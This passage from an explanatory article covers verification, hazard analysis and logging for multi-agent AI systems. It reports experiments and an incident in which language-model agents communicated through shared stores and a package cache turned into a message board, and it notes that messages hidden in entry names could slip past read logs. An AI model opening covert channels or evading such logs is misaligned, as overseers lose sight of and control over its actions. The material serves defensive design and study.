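Later work has applied similar methods to more realistic collectives. *Intuitive Modelling and Formal Analysis of Collective Behaviour in Foraging Ants* (2023) combines simulation with formal verification to study how ants gradually find the shortest path using pheromones. *Modelling Flocks of Birds and Colonies of Ants from the Bottom Up* (2023) builds such models in small steps that are easy to refine. *Compositional Design, Implementation, and Verification of Swarms* (2026) covers machines that share events and can keep working while disconnected. Earlier models had to treat each of these swarms as a whole,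 but the new theory lets engineers combine existing swarms.

### Letting a computer find the rules

A model checker needs the agents' rules as input. A designer might prefer to supply only the specification and have a computer find rules that meet it, or report that none exist. For a single controller with full information, a computer can always do this in principle. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in *Distributed Reactive Systems Are Hard to Synthesize* (1990) that no algorithm can do it for every system with several controllers.

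Even for a system of just two controllers, no algorithm can always determine whether controllers that satisfy a given specification exist. Suppose each controller receives its own requests from outside and cannot see the other's. The specification requires both to write out the successive steps of a computer program when asked. If both have received the same number of requests, their answers must match, and if one is a single step ahead, its answer must follow correctly from the other's. Because neither controller can tell how far the other has got, the only safe strategy is to write out the program's true course. The specification can also require the program to stop. Suitable controllers then exist only if it does, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can always determine.

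In *Uniform Distributed Synthesis* (2005), Bernd Finkbeiner and Sven Schewe identified exactly which arrangements avoid this problem. They are the ones without an information fork, in which two controllers each receive information from outside that the other doesn't. An algorithm can always find suitable controllers for an arrangement without a fork, or establish that there are none, but no algorithm can do so for every specification if there is a fork. Without a fork, the controllers can be ordered so that each has at least as much information as the next. Witsenhausen's two controllers can't be ordered this way, because the first observes the starting state and the second observes the noise.

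A chain of command has no fork if each lower agent learns everything from the agent above it. Many real chains do have a fork. In the cascade, only the outer controller reads the temperature and only the inner one reads the flow meter, so each has information the other lacks. Connecting the flow meter to the outer controller as well would remove the fork.

A system with a shared medium may or may not have a fork. If all the agents read the same notice board and observe nothing else, they know the same things, so there is no fork. A fork appears if two of them also have private observations. Adding a channel between those two doesn't necessarily remove it, because the specification may fix what they must send over it. Whether synthesis is possible therefore depends on who observes what, and replacing the medium with commands doesn't by itself help.

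The result concerns finding rules. A computer can still check given rules for a fixed number of finite agents. A designer can also have it search for controllers up to a certain size, but if the search fails, larger controllers might still work. Even without a fork, the time needed to find rules can grow extremely fast as the chain gets longer.

### Drawing the environment in a hazard analysis

All these methods require knowing the agents' rules or being free to choose them. A language model has no written response rule and no list of features that determine what it will do. A designer can still prove things about the software around it. For example, if the store rejects any write that would change the signal by more than 0.003, and each of 100 agents can write once per step, together they can't change the signal by more than 0.3 per step, whatever the models output. Such a proof establishes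 limits on what reaches the medium, but it can't show that the agents will do anything useful.

Hazard analysis is a less formal option. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, treats accidents as failures of control. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could cause them, then draws the system as a diagram of controllers and controlled processes. The next steps are to look for control actions that would be unsafe and work out how each could come about. An action may be unsafe because a controller takes it, fails to take it, takes it at the wrong moment or continues it for too long.

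*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AI systems. It provides prompts to help analysts find causes in each part of a control loop, such as a controller with a mistaken model of the process, or a delayed sensor. The method is useful partly because it covers hazards that arise without any component breaking. As the paper points out, the AIs in a system can create a hazard even when each behaves exactly as its developers trained it to. In the signal example, the upper agent's steady addition of 2 is correct until someone else adds 0.5.

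However, Barrett and colleagues focus on a simple control loop and say that they have not yet fully addressed systems with several AI agents or with no single controller. The usual diagram has arrows for commands going down and feedback coming up. An analyst who drew only those arrows for the Tampere experiment would show four agents, each with instructions and its own scratch store, and no connection between them. Yet two of the agents could solve their tasks only because they shared a store.

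The analyst can fix this by drawing each medium as a separate box, with an arrow from every agent that can write to it and an arrow to every agent that can read it. Ten agents sharing one store need 20 arrows, while connecting every agent directly to every other would take 90. The analyst can then treat each write as a control action, even if it isn't meant to control another agent, and ask what happens if it is missing, late, out of date or from an unexpected source. The same questions apply to changes in the medium itself, because a trace that fades too slowly can be as harmful as a wrong command.

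An analysis like this can reveal a dangerous path before anyone builds the system. It can't show how likely an accident is. It also can't show that the list of paths is complete, because an analyst who doesn't know that two agents share a store won't include the paths through it.

### Testing by changing the medium

Experiments can find some connections that a diagram leaves out. By making the Tampere store private or filling it in advance, Abrahamsson and colleagues could test whether a path existed, instead of only watching whether agents happened to use it.

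They also changed the timing. In the original study each agent proceeded at its own pace, so the results might have depended on which model was quicker. In the follow-up, no agent could take its next step until all the others had taken the current one. The results stayed close to the earlier ones. Timing could still have an effect, because a slow agent could see what a faster one had written during the same step. To prevent that, the software would have to show every agent a snapshot of the store from the start of the step.

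A test of this kind applies only to the system as tested. The paired agents running Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote nothing in 100 runs of the original study, which suggests a true rate of at most about 4% on ordinary statistical assumptions. In the replication, with the same prompts, they wrote in 10 of 49 runs. GPT-5.4 mini was sensitive to how much reasoning the researchers requested. In the replication, at least one agent read another's entry in 22 of 30 usable runs with no reasoning requested, compared with 7 of 28 with a little. The two sets of usable runs covered different tasks, so the reasoning setting may not explain the whole difference.

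Rare failures also take many runs to rule out. A failure that never occurs in 50 runs could still have a true rate of about 7%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, a designer would need about 3,000 runs without a failure, and would have to start again after changing the model, the prompt or the online service. Even then, the result would only cover situations like those tested. A proof about the leader election covers every order of events in its model, which no number of runs can do.

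### Separating and logging shared state

A designer who can't predict what agents will do with a shared store can instead limit which agents share it. If the software gives each agent its own store, no agent can influence another through a store. This is one of the few guarantees about language-model agents that hold for any model and any prompt, because it doesn't depend on how the agents respond.

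The guarantee covers only that store. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents sharing a cache for software packages noticed paths that other agents had fetched from it and turned part of it into a message board. Nobody had designed the cache for communication, so separating the agents' memory would not have been enough to stop them from communicating.

Complete separation would also stop an upper agent from steering through the store, so a compromise is to let only the upper agent write to it and let the others read. The software then keeps the contract's w at zero, and the designer doesn't have to rely on the agents' promises. But the upper agent can't learn from that store how the others have responded, so it needs another way to observe them. The arrangement is also closer to a public announcement than to a shared environment.

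When several agents do need to write, the next best option is a log that records who wrote each value and who read it. Software can then report every cross-agent read, which Abrahamsson and colleagues consider a usable warning signal that takes few resources to produce. They advise leaving out accidental reads like GPT-5 nano's, in which an agent returns to its own entry and finds that another agent has overwritten it.

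A log shows that one agent read another's entry, but not whether the entry affected what the reader did or whether the writer expected anyone to read it. The log may also miss some messages, because an agent could put a message in an entry's name, and any agent that lists the store sees all the names. The software should therefore log listings as well as reads.

All of this requires somebody with authority over the store. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems governed by one organisation, systems where several organisations agree on common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A single organisation can enforce the limits on w by refusing writes. Several organisations can write the limits into an agreement, but each has to trust the others or inspect their logs, and each may have reasons to exceed its share.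 On the open internet, an upper agent may see that somebody is adding 0.5 at every step, but it may have no way to identify them or make them stop.
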